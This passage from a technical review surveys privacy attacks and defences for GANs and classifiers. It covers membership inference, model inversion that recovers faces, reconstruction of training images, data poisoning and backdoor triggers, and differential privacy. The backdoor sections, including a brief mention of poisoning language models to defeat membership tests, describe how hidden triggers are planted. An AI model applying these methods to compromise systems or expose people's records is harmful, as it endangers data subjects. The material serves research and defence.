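*Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 57 datasets. The same neighbour-counting attack had the highest AUC more often than any other attack, but in only 16 per cent of cases. The attacks often disagreed about individual records, so the researchers combined them. A majority vote ranked 3.7 on average among eleven methods, compared with 5.5 for the best single attack. The vote was seldom the best method, but it rarely failed badly,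 which suits an attacker who doesn't know what produced the data. These rankings pool three GANs with six other generators, so they don't show which attack works best on GANs.

The benchmarks also give conflicting results for distance attacks. Subtracting the distance to the nearest reference record from the distance to the nearest generated record improved the average ranking in *Synth-MIA* and worsened it in the larger comparison. But both papers print a formula that ranks candidates by the sum of the two distances. If the code follows this formula, it favours easy records instead of correcting for difficulty, and neither result tests calibration.

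### Intensive-care records

Chen and colleagues used patient data that reduced each person to a single list of features. Hospitals also want to share time series, such as a patient's heart rate and blood pressure over a stay in intensive care. In *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) carried out what they believe is the first broad audit of generators for such data. They tested a GAN called GHOSTS, a language model, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model.

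The training data came from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and covered 21,057 intensive-care stays by 16,320 patients. Each record had nine measurements over time, along with attributes such as age and sex. The researchers kept a similar number of stays as non-members, all from other patients. They also tested a more realistic attacker, who had no further records from the same source and instead used 8,348 stays from eICU, a database covering other US hospitals.

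The established attacks were ineffective when the training set was large enough. This agrees with earlier results for GANs, where Chen and colleagues' simplest attack fell to the level of guessing once the training set reached 20,000 faces. The conclusion also covers the other three kinds of generator, so it gives no reason to prefer a GAN. It does not establish that patients with unusual histories are safe. In classifiers, such records can be highly exposed even when the attack's average success is close to guessing, and an audit would have to test them separately to find out whether the same is true of these generators.

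## Using a generator to recover a classifier's training data

In model inversion, an attacker who has a trained classifier and the name of a class tries to produce inputs typical of that class. Unlike membership inference, this does not require a candidate record to test. The result may be an average member of the class, a recognisable person or an actual training image, which leak very different information.

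The simplest attack starts from a random image and changes its pixels to raise the classifier's confidence. With deep networks, this tends to produce a meaningless pattern that the classifier still labels with high confidence. A generator can restrict the search to realistic images. The attacker can train the generator against the classifier while the classifier is still learning, or beforehand on public images.

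### A shared classifier as the discriminator

In collaborative or federated learning, several participants train one classifier without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own examples, sends the parameter changes to a server, and downloads the combined result. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) showed that a participant can use this classifier as the discriminator for a private generator.

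Suppose the victim has images of classes a and b. The attacker has images of b and has also registered a label c, for which no real images exist. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The victim downloads the parameters, trains on a and b, and uploads the changes.
2. The attacker downloads the parameters and copies the classifier.
3. The attacker trains a generator to make images that the copy assigns to a.
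4. The attacker labels these images c, trains the classifier on them and on b, and uploads the changes.

The victim trains the classifier to label real images "a", while the attacker trains it to label generated images "c". Together they train it to distinguish real images from generated ones, which is a discriminator's task. The victim's updates have to carry finer detail about "a" to keep the two classes apart, and the generator learns from that detail.

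The attacker must take part in training, know the labels and the network design, and see the parameters, but does not need to control the server. The classifier must also be learning. The generator began to give good results once the classifier's accuracy reached about 80 per cent, and failed when the participants added so much noise for privacy that the classifier learned nothing.

In one experiment, the victim had handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and the attacker had 5 to 9. The attacker's generator produced recognisable versions of the victim's digits even when the participants exchanged only a tenth of the parameters, and the decoy class made the images visibly sharper. In another experiment, 40 participants each had photographs of one person, from a collection with ten photographs per person, and the attacker had no data. The generator produced a good likeness of the targeted person. Hitaj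 and colleagues judged the images by eye.

They describe the output as prototypes of a class, not copies of training images. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also classes the attack as one that recovers categories. The harm depends on what the class contains. A prototype of a "horse" class reveals little beyond the meaning of the label, but when all the images in a class show one person, the prototype shows that person's face.

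### Searching a generator trained on public images

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, attack a classifier after its training has finished. They first train a GAN on public images that show none of the people in the private training set. They then search for the latent vector z that minimises

L_prior(z) + λ × L_id(z)

where

L_prior(z) = −D(G(z)) and L_id(z) = −log C(G(z))

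G and D are the public GAN's generator and discriminator, and C is the target classifier's probability for the chosen person. The first term penalises unrealistic images and the second penalises images for which C is low. With λ = 100, the setting in the experiments, raising C from 1 to 99 per cent lowers the total by about 460. The search uses gradients computed through the classifier and the generator, so the attacker needs the classifier's parameters. It runs for 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points, and the attacker keeps the image with the lowest L_id.

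*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) explains why the generator helps. A classifier's gradients mostly point away from realistic images, and the generator keeps only the part of them that leads to another image it can produce.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers trained on 30,000 CelebA photographs of 1,000 people. They trained the generator on photographs of other people from the same collection. A separate evaluation classifier identified the person in each reconstruction. The table shows the percentage it identified correctly.

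| Target classifier | Changing pixels directly | Public generator alone | Generator guided by the target | Right name among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 53 |
| ResNet-152 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 72 |
| face.evoLVe | 0 | 0 | 46 | 76 |

Guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The public generator alone made realistic faces of the wrong people, so the information about identity must have come from the target classifier.

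### Accuracy and exposure

The more accurate classifiers in this experiment were also the more exposed. Zhang, Jia and colleagues prove a general version of this link. Let y be a person's label, x_s the sensitive part of an image and x_n whatever part the attacker already has. The classifier's predictive power is the average amount by which the sensitive part improves its prediction:

U = E[log p(y | x_s, x_n) − log p(y | x_n)]

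The average is over all real images of that person, not just the training images. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's best estimate of the sensitive part is

q(x_s) = p(x_s | x_n) × p(y | x_s, x_n) / p(y | x_n)

where p(x_s | x_n) comes from public images. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

distance(truth, q) = distance(truth, public estimate) − U

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The public estimate does not depend on the classifier, so any increase in U brings the attacker's estimate closer to the true distribution by the same amount.

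Yeom and colleagues had argued that overfitting makes inversion easier, but an overfitted classifier has a lower U than one that does equally well in training and generalises, which suggests that it is harder to invert. The two results concern different attackers. Yeom and colleagues' attacker already knows the overall distribution of the data and wants a fact about one training record, which can be learned only from the classifier's dependence on that record. Zhang, Jia and colleagues' attacker wants to learn what a class looks like, and can learn more from a classifier that generalises well. Dropout, a precaution against overfitting, can therefore increase exposure to inversion. In Zhang, Jia and colleagues' experiments, changes that raised predictive power, including dropout and more training data, generally made the attack more successful.

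If this account is right, inversion should fail on a network that has only memorised. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested this by shuffling the labels of a face dataset. The network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the training images but 0.1 per cent on new photographs. The reconstructed faces were much farther from the training images than a normal network's, at a distance of 1.25 on a face-similarity scale compared with 0.77. However, with shuffled labels a class no longer corresponds to one person, so it has no typical face to recover. The network's parameters might still contain information about individual photographs that this attack cannot extract.

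Torp and colleagues link the exposure to a classifier's robustness, meaning how well it copes with tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image, and doubt that accuracy itself is the cause. Across 18 classifiers, with and without defences, robustness closely predicted the attack's success, and ordinary accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction. But one of their robustness measures uses changes so small that its value is within five points of ordinary accuracy for 15 of the 18 classifiers. A regression can hardly separate the effects of two such similar quantities, and the estimated effect of accuracy has a very wide margin of error.

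### Whether the face is the right person's

An evaluation classifier can make the same mistakes as the target classifier. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, point out that researchers usually train both on the same photographs for the same task. The search may then find an image that both classifiers assign to the target person but no human would recognise.

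They re-examined 27 combinations of attack, classifier and data. They gave Google's multimodal model Gemini 2.0 each reconstruction along with four real photographs of the target, and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same individual. The table gives some of the success rates, with the published attacks listed in the first column.

| Attack | Private images | Generator's training images | Standard evaluation | Gemini 2.0 |
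|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| LOMMA | CelebA | CelebA | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| PPA | Stanford Dogs | AFHQ | 82.0% | 74.6% |

No attack reached 80 per cent when Gemini was the evaluator, although several scored above 90 on the standard measure. The Gemini score for dogs is among the closest to its standard score, perhaps because each class is a breed, so an image of any typical dog of that breed counts as a match.

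Ho and colleagues attribute the false successes to adversarial features, patterns that influence classifiers without changing what a person sees. In one experiment, the evaluation classifier labelled as the target 89 per cent of the reconstructions that had failed to show the target. When ordinary photographs of strangers were each paired with a random name, it gave that name to only 0.9 per cent of them. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Unlike a stranger paired with a random name, a failed reconstruction may still resemble the target a little, and a classifier that must choose among the people it was trained to recognise would then pick the target.

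Gemini also makes mistakes. Ho and colleagues compared its answers with human judgements on 215 reconstructions about which at least three of four people agreed. Gemini accepted 95 per cent of those that people accepted, but also 23 per cent of those that people rejected, so some of its success rates may still be too high. However, they put the standard evaluation's false-positive rate at 44 per cent when people are the judges, and the rate was higher with Gemini as the judge in 22 of the 23 combinations without a defence. The standard evaluation clearly overstates success, but it is less certain by how much.

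A failed attack does not prove that a classifier holds little information about its training data. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied three defences that raised classifiers' average confidence on strangers' faces from 42 per cent to between 60 and 90 per cent. Against these defences, the attack's search soon reaches a face that the classifier confidently accepts as the target, the gradients fade, and the search stops far from the target. Dividing the defended classifiers' raw scores by a larger constant softened their outputs without changing the predicted labels, and the attack's measured accuracy rose from 29 to 84 per cent. Much of the information was therefore still there, and an attacker with the parameters could make the same adjustment.

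### What the public generator contributes

Whether a reconstructed face is recognisable depends partly on the generator, because the attacker can only produce faces that the generator can make. Ho and colleagues' results allow eight comparisons in which the attack and the target classifier are the same and only the public images used to train the generator differ. In seven of them, Gemini's recognition rate for reconstructed CelebA faces was 25 to 35 percentage points lower when the generator was trained on FFHQ instead of CelebA. In the eighth, replacing FFHQ with MetFaces, which contains faces from works of art, left almost none of the FaceScrub reconstructions recognisable.

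*The Secret Revealer* suggests how much the public generator and the target classifier each contribute to the recovered faces. The generator's faces matched the real person's apparent sex 51 per cent of the time without the target and 74 per cent with it. Matches rose from 78 to 90 per cent for glasses and from 61 to 70 per cent for youth. Across six such attributes, the target added between 9 and 23 percentage points.

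The generator contributes more when the attacker already has part of the photograph. With the centre of the face hidden, a generator using only public knowledge produced the right identity 34 per cent of the time, compared with 78 to 82 per cent when the target classifier guided it. A good part of an 80 per cent success rate in this setting therefore comes from the visible pixels and the public images.

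In a more extreme case, Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8 per cent of the pixels in every training photograph before training a face classifier. It still classified 91.0 per cent of test images correctly, and inversion succeeded 59 per cent of the time by the standard evaluation. The success rate was 63 per cent for an ordinary classifier whose training they stopped early, at 91.7 per cent accuracy. They conclude that attackers can reconstruct training data that the model never saw. It seems more likely that the remaining pixels were enough to tell the people apart, and that the generator then supplied plausible faces to match. These faces may resemble the people in the photographs, but they are not evidence that the classifier stored the missing pixels.

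### Reconstructing training images from the parameters

Recovering an actual training image requires a different method. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, did so without a generator, using only a classifier's parameters. They rely on a theorem about certain two-class networks that have fitted all their training examples. If training continues, the parameters θ approach, apart from their overall scale, a solution of

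θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇Φ(x_i)

Here x_i is a training image, y_i is its label (+1 or −1), and ∇Φ(x_i) describes how the network's output on that image changes with each parameter. The weight λ_i is zero except for images on the margin, the ones the network classifies least decisively.

The attacker knows the network's parameters θ and searches for images and weights that satisfy the equation. A set of 500 CIFAR-10 images has about 1.5 million unknown pixel values. Each of the network's roughly 4.1 million parameters provides an equation, so there may be enough information to determine the images. The search recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but clearly recognisable as particular photographs. Ordinary inversion of the same kind of network, without a generator, produced only blurred class representatives.

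The conditions were restrictive:

- The network was small and fully connected, and distinguished only animals from vehicles. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, proved harder and the researchers left them for later.
- The training set had 500 images, and larger sets made reconstruction more difficult.
- The first layer started from extremely small weights, and training ran for a million passes, until the loss was below 0.000001. Ordinary starting weights and shorter training gave poorer reconstructions.
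- The method can recover only images on the margin.

The researchers also ran 100 searches with 1,000 candidate images each, then found the best results by comparing them with the training set, which an attacker could not do.

*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and to 5,000 training images, and used ordinary weight decay instead of the tiny starting weights. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), such attacks still work only with at most a few thousand examples, and mostly with simple, fully connected networks.

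The equation can also have false solutions. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that an attacker can often replace one image with two others, or merge two into one, and still satisfy the equation. In a simple case, a pixel value of 0.5 with weight 2 has the same effect as values of 0.3 and 0.7 with weight 1 each, if both new images activate the same units in the network. If the training images do not vary in every direction, some false solutions lie arbitrarily far from the real data.

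Refael and colleagues conclude that the attack needs prior knowledge of the data. When they shifted all the CIFAR pixel values by 0.5 without adjusting the attack to match, it recovered only vague likenesses, and with a shift of 5 it failed. But most attackers would know the normal range of pixel values, and Haim and colleagues used that range in their search. Knowing the range may also explain why Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved reconstruction, while Refael and colleagues prove that it leaves more room for false solutions. Many of those solutions would lie outside the normal range.

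Searching only a generator's outputs can still produce false solutions. In *Training Data Reconstruction*, Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) found that searches from random starting points can produce natural-looking images that were never in the training set. An attacker who recovers a convincing photograph cannot tell from the image alone whether the classifier was trained on it.

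## Inserting malicious examples into the training data

Most of the attacks so far extract information from a model trained on data that nobody has tampered with. An attacker who can contribute to the training data can instead add examples for the model to memorise, which security researchers call poisoning. If the poisoned model behaves normally except on inputs with a secret mark, or trigger, the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

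Some of these attacks need only altered data, while others need control of the training procedure, such as the loss function or the finished parameters. Only the data attacks exploit a model's tendency to memorise its training data, because an attacker who controls training can build in behaviour that ordinary training would never produce.

### A hidden rule in a classifier

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added marked copies of some MNIST digits to the training set. Each copy had one bright pixel in the corner and the label of the next digit up. The network misclassified 0.48 per cent of ordinary test images, compared with 0.50 per cent for a network trained without the marked copies, but it gave the attacker's label to more than 99 per cent of marked test images. The attack worked even when marked images made up 10 per cent of the training set.

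They also attacked a network that detects US traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified more than 90 per cent of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of the original 90 per cent. A developer who checked only the test accuracy would have had little reason to suspect an attack, because an ordinary test set contains no images with the sticker.

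Gu and colleagues assumed that a dishonest contractor trains the network, and in some of the digit experiments they adjusted the training settings as well as the data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed that changing the training data alone can create a backdoor. Their attacker knew neither the network nor the rest of the training set. In a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training photographs, around 50 inserted photographs created a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Anyone whose photograph carried the attacker's pattern was likely to pass as the target person.

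### In what sense the classifier memorises a backdoor

Suppose a classifier computes a score between −2 and 2 from the main part of an image, adds v times the brightness of one corner pixel, and answers "7" if the total is positive. In ordinary images that pixel always has a brightness of 0, so they don't constrain v. Inserting training images labelled "7" in which the pixel has a brightness of 1 can raise v to 5. Any image with that pixel brightness then has a total of at least 3, so the classifier answers "7", and its predictions on ordinary images don't change.

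Manoj and Blum (2021) generalise this idea in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They define memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of classifier can label arbitrarily while still labelling all normal data correctly. In their two-class framework, a backdoor is possible only if this capacity is above zero. They also prove that in cases like the corner pixel, enough inserted examples will work, whatever their share of the data. This fits the result with 50 photographs among 600,000.

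A backdoor is therefore memorisation in the sense that only the inserted examples support the behaviour. But the network has learned a rule that also works on new marked images, so it need not have stored any individual image. Feldman's memorisation score would probably miss the backdoor, since removing one of 50 marked examples leaves 49 that support the same rule. Chen, Liu and colleagues also describe an attack closer to memorising a single example. It uses one photograph as the key, and five inserted samples were enough to make the system recognise similar images as the target person.

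### Making other people's records easier to identify

Poisoning can also expose records that the attacker did not contribute. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who has a copy of someone's record, wants to know whether it is in the training set, and can insert data before training. The attacker needs the victim's copy to change the model's confidence about the record as much as possible. Inserting correctly labelled copies would not help, because the model would then be confident about the record whether or not the victim's copy was there.

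Outliers make the largest difference, so the attack inserts mislabelled copies of an ordinary record to turn it into an outlier. The effect is easiest to see in a classifier that takes a majority vote among the three nearest training examples. The attacker inserts two exact copies of a labrador photograph, one labelled "dog" and one "cat", and a slightly altered copy labelled "cat". The classifier's answer for the original photograph then reveals with certainty whether it was in the training set. If it was, the three nearest examples are the original and its two exact copies, and the majority label is "dog". If it wasn't, the three nearest are the inserted images, and the majority label is "cat".

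Neural networks are less predictable, but the same principle applies. For one CIFAR-10 image of a ship, the model's confidence in the right label was between 99.99 and 100 per cent with the image in the training set, and between 99.98 and 100 per cent without it. Adding 16 mislabelled copies to the training set changed these ranges to 0.4 to 28.5 per cent with the image and 0 to 2.4 per cent without it. The model was much less confident about the ship, but its confidence was a far better indicator of whether the original image had been in the training set.

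Tramèr and colleagues combined the poisoning with LiRA, the attack that compares the target model with shadow models, and tested the combined attack on 250 random images from each dataset.

| Target images | TPR at 0.1% FPR, no poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 7% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 22% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, the 5% hardest to identify | 0.1% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, the 5% easiest to identify | 73% | little change |

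The 59 per cent figure comes from inserting eight copies per target, or about 0.03 per cent of the training set. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, poisoning raises the attack's precision from about 41 to 86 per cent. The third row matters most for privacy because poisoning removes much of the protection that people with ordinary records usually have.

Inserting malicious examples also reduces the computation the attack needs. With 16 copies per target, a single confidence threshold for all images reached a TPR of 43 per cent without shadow models, up from 0.1 per cent with no copies.

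Test accuracy fell from 92 to 88 per cent when the researchers poisoned all 250 targets at once, using up to 4,000 mislabelled images. The attacker must also know the target record, or a close match, before training starts. The researchers took only basic precautions against overfitting, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on the more strongly regularised networks of Jebreel and colleagues.

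An attacker who supplies half the training data can make everyone else's records more vulnerable at once. Tramèr and colleagues raised the TPR across the other party's data from 9 to 16 per cent by giving all the attacker's images the same label. This could happen if two hospitals trained a model jointly under encryption, which hides each hospital's data from the other but does not stop either from contributing harmful data.

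*A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) criticises earlier poisoning attacks for adding little leakage, reducing accuracy or being detectable by privacy audits. Its own attack alters the training code instead, which requires much more access. Poisoning can also hide membership. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of language models and made membership tests much less accurate than guessing. An auditor who cannot vouch for the training data should therefore be cautious about both positive and negative membership results.

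### Chosen images from a generator

A GAN's generator takes a latent vector as input, so its trigger is a particular latent vector or kind of latent vector. In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) set the last number in the vector to −100, which normal random draws practically never produce. They trained the generator against two discriminators. One compared its ordinary outputs with the full dataset, and the other compared its triggered outputs with images the attacker chose, such as only the women in CelebA. On three datasets, the FID of the ordinary outputs stayed within about 2 per cent of a clean GAN's.

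Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, add a term to the generator's loss:

loss = L_stealth + λ × ‖G(z_trigger) − x_target‖²

The first term keeps ordinary outputs normal, and the second makes the trigger vector produce the target image. The attacker can train a generator this way from scratch, or retrain a finished one without its training data. On CIFAR-10, the FID was 51.4 for the clean generator and 51.5 and 51.6 for two retrained ones. The researchers drew a million ordinary samples from each and found nothing that resembled the target. They also made a copy of StyleGAN produce a stop sign instead of a face for one latent vector. This took less than a day on one graphics processor, while training StyleGAN takes about 41 days.

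Both attacks require control of training or of the finished model. The squared-error term in Rawat and colleagues' loss compares an output directly with the target image, which an ordinary GAN's loss never does. Their results show that a generator has the capacity to store an arbitrary image, but not that adversarial training would make it store an image inserted into the training data.

The attacker must also control or predict the latent vector to use the backdoor. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) argues that similar triggers in diffusion models have little practical value, because an attacker cannot access the random seed on a victim's machine. The same objection applies to GANs. But Rawat and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of an offensive output could force a company to withdraw a generator and everything built with it.

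### Poisoning a GAN through its data alone

A dataset for an ordinary GAN contains images but no latent vectors, so an attacker who inserts images can't choose which vector will produce them. If 1,000 of 10,000 training images show the attacker's target, a generator that learns the data perfectly will produce the target in one sample out of ten. Rawat and colleagues found that they had to poison at least 10 per cent of the data to get a reasonable likeness of the target. At that level the poisoning was easy to notice and made training unstable.

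An attacker can also target the discriminator, because it is a classifier that trains directly on the data. Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, simulated four hospitals that each train a GAN on 1,000 images of skin lesions and share only their generators, which a server averages. One hospital pasted the same small coloured patch, covering 0.39 per cent of the image, onto all its training images but otherwise followed the protocol. Its discriminator's loss soon fell almost to zero, its generator stopped receiving useful feedback, and averaging spread the damage to the other hospitals' generators. The FID of the shared generator rose from 122 to 394. A longer version of the paper, *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022), reports similar damage on chest X-rays.

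Jin and Li compare this to a classifier that overfits a trigger. The comparison is partly right, since the discriminator seems to have relied on the patch instead of the lesion. But every real image it trained on had the patch, so it would also have recognised a new image with the patch, and its near-zero loss does not show that it memorised individual images. The attack also marked a quarter of all the training data, and it ruined the generator instead of giving the attacker a chosen output.

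*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes a less visible attack that changes how often two features occur together. Suppose that, of 100 faces, 50 have an open mouth and 50 wear lipstick, with 25 in each of the four combinations. Replacing 30 faces can leave 40 with both features, 40 with neither, 10 with only an open mouth and 10 with only lipstick. Each feature still appears in half the faces, but the correlation between them has risen from 0 to 0.6.

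The researchers trained ten clean and ten poisoned copies of each model on CelebA. Poisoning raised the correlation between open mouths and lipstick in the generated faces from 0.13 to 0.48 in a GAN based on StyleGAN, and from 0.02 to 0.20 in a diffusion model. Image quality and the frequency of each feature hardly changed. However, the effect on the GAN became statistically significant only when the attacker controlled more than about 10 per cent of the data, and one of the full attacks replaced 58 per cent. The generators learned the altered statistics as they would any other pattern, so this attack does not depend on memorising particular examples.

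### Inputs that are part of the data

An attacker can backdoor a generator through its training data alone when the generator's inputs come from the dataset. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) attacks ControlNet, which guides a diffusion model with an outline or similar map of the desired image. ControlNet trains on images paired with such maps, so an attacker can insert pairs that match a marked map with a prohibited image, without changing the training objective. GANs that translate one image into another also train on input images, so they are plausible targets for the same method, but this experiment does not test them.

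*Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes diffusion models whose images look correct but carry hidden triggers into classifiers trained on them. This attack does not require control of the generator's random input. The transfer may be incomplete, since *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023) reports that a classifier trained on a poisoned diffusion model's output responded less to the trigger than one trained on the original poisoned data. There is slight evidence that GANs could pass on triggers too. When Jin and Li switched to a more stable GAN loss, the images improved, but the coloured patch was still visible in some of them.

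### Which weaknesses GANs share

The attacks differ in both the access they need and the amount of data they alter.

| Attack | Model | What the attacker needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Classifier | Altered data, sometimes also altered training settings | Chosen label for marked images |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues | Classifier | About 50 inserted examples in 600,000 | Chosen label for marked images |
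| Tramèr and colleagues | Classifier | Eight inserted copies per target | Easier membership inference |
| Salem and colleagues | GAN | Control of training | Chosen kind of image for a trigger vector |
| Rawat and colleagues | GAN | Control of training or of a finished generator | Chosen image for a trigger vector |
| Jin and Li | Federated GAN | Marks on a quarter of the data | Ruined images |
| Mohus and colleagues | GAN | More than about 10 per cent of the data | Altered correlations |

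Classifiers and discriminators both tend to rely on any mark that separates their classes, and an attacker can exploit this by altering only the training data. The GAN experiments do not show that a few dozen inserted images can plant a hidden rule in a generator. Reliable generator backdoors come from changing the training process or the model, so they are not evidence that GANs memorise inserted examples as classifiers do.

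Poisoning has also not been shown to increase privacy leakage in GANs. *Truth Serum* covers classifiers and language models, and its method needs a wrong label. In an ordinary GAN, every contributed image enters training as "real", so a contributor cannot insert a copy labelled "generated". A conditional GAN is a more likely target because its discriminator also receives a class label for each image, and a contributor could supply a wrong one. A direct test would add mislabelled copies of some training images to such a GAN's data and measure whether the discriminator's scores then separate members from non-members more clearly.

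## Defences and their costs in both families

Regularisation and transfer learning make typical training records hard to identify, but they don't guarantee protection for any particular record. Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about any single record, but it requires noise during training, which makes the model perform worse. Researchers have therefore also proposed defences that reduce performance less, but they can judge how well these defences work only by attacking them.

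### What differential privacy guarantees

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in at most one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D₀ and D₁ and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, one training record can change the probability of any result the developer releases, such as the trained parameters, by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With m training records, δ has to be far below 1/m. Otherwise the definition would allow a procedure that publishes one training record at random, which exposes each person with probability 1/m and so satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/m.

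The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D₀ contain a record x, let D₁ contain another record in its place, and let S be all the trained models for which an attack answers "member" about x. The left side is then the attack's TPR on x, and the probability on the right is its FPR:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

At an FPR of 0.1 per cent, differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ close to 0 limits the TPR to about 0.27 per cent, compared with the 8.4 per cent that LiRA reached on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, at most 2.7 per cent of the attacker's "member" answers can be correct at ε = 1. The limit on the TPR rises to 0.74 per cent at ε = 2, 5.5 per cent at ε = 4 and 40 per cent at ε = 6. From about ε = 7 upwards, it no longer restricts the TPR at this FPR.

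The derivation does not depend on the attacker's method or on the other records, so the limit protects outliers as well as typical records, even if the attacker has poisoned the rest of the training set.

The guarantee of differential privacy covers only one record. For a person with k records, it weakens to kε, so an ε of 0.1 per photograph becomes 30 for someone with 300 photographs. Differential privacy also does not hide what many records have in common, which is what model inversion recovers.

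### Clipping and noise

The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch at each training step and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C. It then adds up the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to C to every parameter's total, and updates the model.

Suppose the clipping limit C is 1. Clipping leaves the gradient of an ordinary labrador photograph unchanged if its length is 0.2, but shortens the gradient of a labrador photograph wrongly labelled "truck" from 20 to 1. Adding or removing one photograph therefore changes the sum of the gradients by at most 1, and the noise hides a change of that size. Each training step still reveals a little about the training data, and an accounting method combines all the steps into a final ε and δ.

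The noise affects large models more. In a model with a million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 1 per parameter has a total length of about 1,000, the same as the sum of 1,000 clipped gradients, each of length 1, that all point the same way. Larger batches help because the signal grows with the batch while the noise stays the same.

### Where the noise goes in a GAN

In a classifier, all the released parameters are trained directly on private records, whereas in a GAN only the discriminator's are. The generator learns from random latent vectors and the discriminator, and no computation on the output of a differentially private procedure can weaken its privacy guarantee. As Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *PrivGAN*, training the discriminator with differential privacy therefore makes the generator differentially private too. The developer can then release either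 network, or any number of samples.

The argument fails if the real data enters training by another route. In hybrids with a reconstruction loss, for example, the generator needs its own noise. Adaptive discriminator augmentation would also need noise, because it sets its strength from the discriminator's scores on the training images.

### What private training costs

The definition also limits how well a classifier can memorise a label. If 10 per cent of training runs without x produce a classifier that gives x its training label, at most 27 per cent of runs with x can do so when ε = 1.

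Feldman's numerical example has ten equally common classes, so a guess about a subtype with no other examples is right 10 per cent of the time. His formula then implies that a private classifier loses at least almost 6 percentage points of accuracy with ε = 1 and about 2 points with ε = 2. A classifier that fits none of these single examples loses about 7 points. The real loss from privacy may be higher, since noise also makes common patterns harder to learn.

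Developers can keep most of a classifier's accuracy by adding very little noise in DP-SGD. Aerni and colleagues compared DP-SGD tuned this way with five defences that offer no formal guarantee, and none of the five did better. Clipping and light noise can thus be a good practical defence even when, as in this comparison, ε is so large that the formal guarantee is meaningless.

Private training can make a GAN's images much less useful. Shateri and colleagues compared a standard GAN with DP-GAN, which trains the discriminator privately, and measured the usefulness of the generated images by a classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell from 96.9 to 59.7 per cent on MNIST and from 81.0 to 56.2 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. The paper describes this measure inconsistently, once as training on real images and testing on generated ones and once as the reverse, but the drop is large either way.

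They also report δ = 0.0001 without giving ε. If the models were trained on a tenth of each dataset, as in the paper's other experiments, there were about 7,000 training images. With that many images, this δ would allow a procedure that published a random training image in seven runs out of ten.

Mukherjee and colleagues obtained usable images from a private GAN at ε = 25 and 100, which they describe as among the lower values that worked. Since e^25 is about 72 billion, the privacy guarantee was practically meaningless even at the smaller value. They could not get reasonable images from PATE-GAN, another private design. These experiments used small networks and small training sets, and more data should ease the trade-off between privacy and image quality.

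### The privacy of generated samples

A developer who releases only synthetic data might hope to do without noise. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, prove that samples from an ordinary GAN have some differential privacy of their own. For n samples from a GAN trained on m records, the guarantee holds with

δ ≈ c × n / (m × ε(1 − e^(−ε)))

where c depends on the networks. The proof has four steps:

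1. Replacing one record in m changes the average score that any discriminator gives the data by at most a constant divided by m.
2. A perfectly trained generator matches its data as far as the discriminators can tell, so generators trained on neighbouring datasets also differ by about 1/m.
3. The discriminators are assumed to be rich enough to detect any difference between two generators, so the generated distributions themselves must be close.
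4. Each further sample reveals the same small amount again, which gives the factor n.

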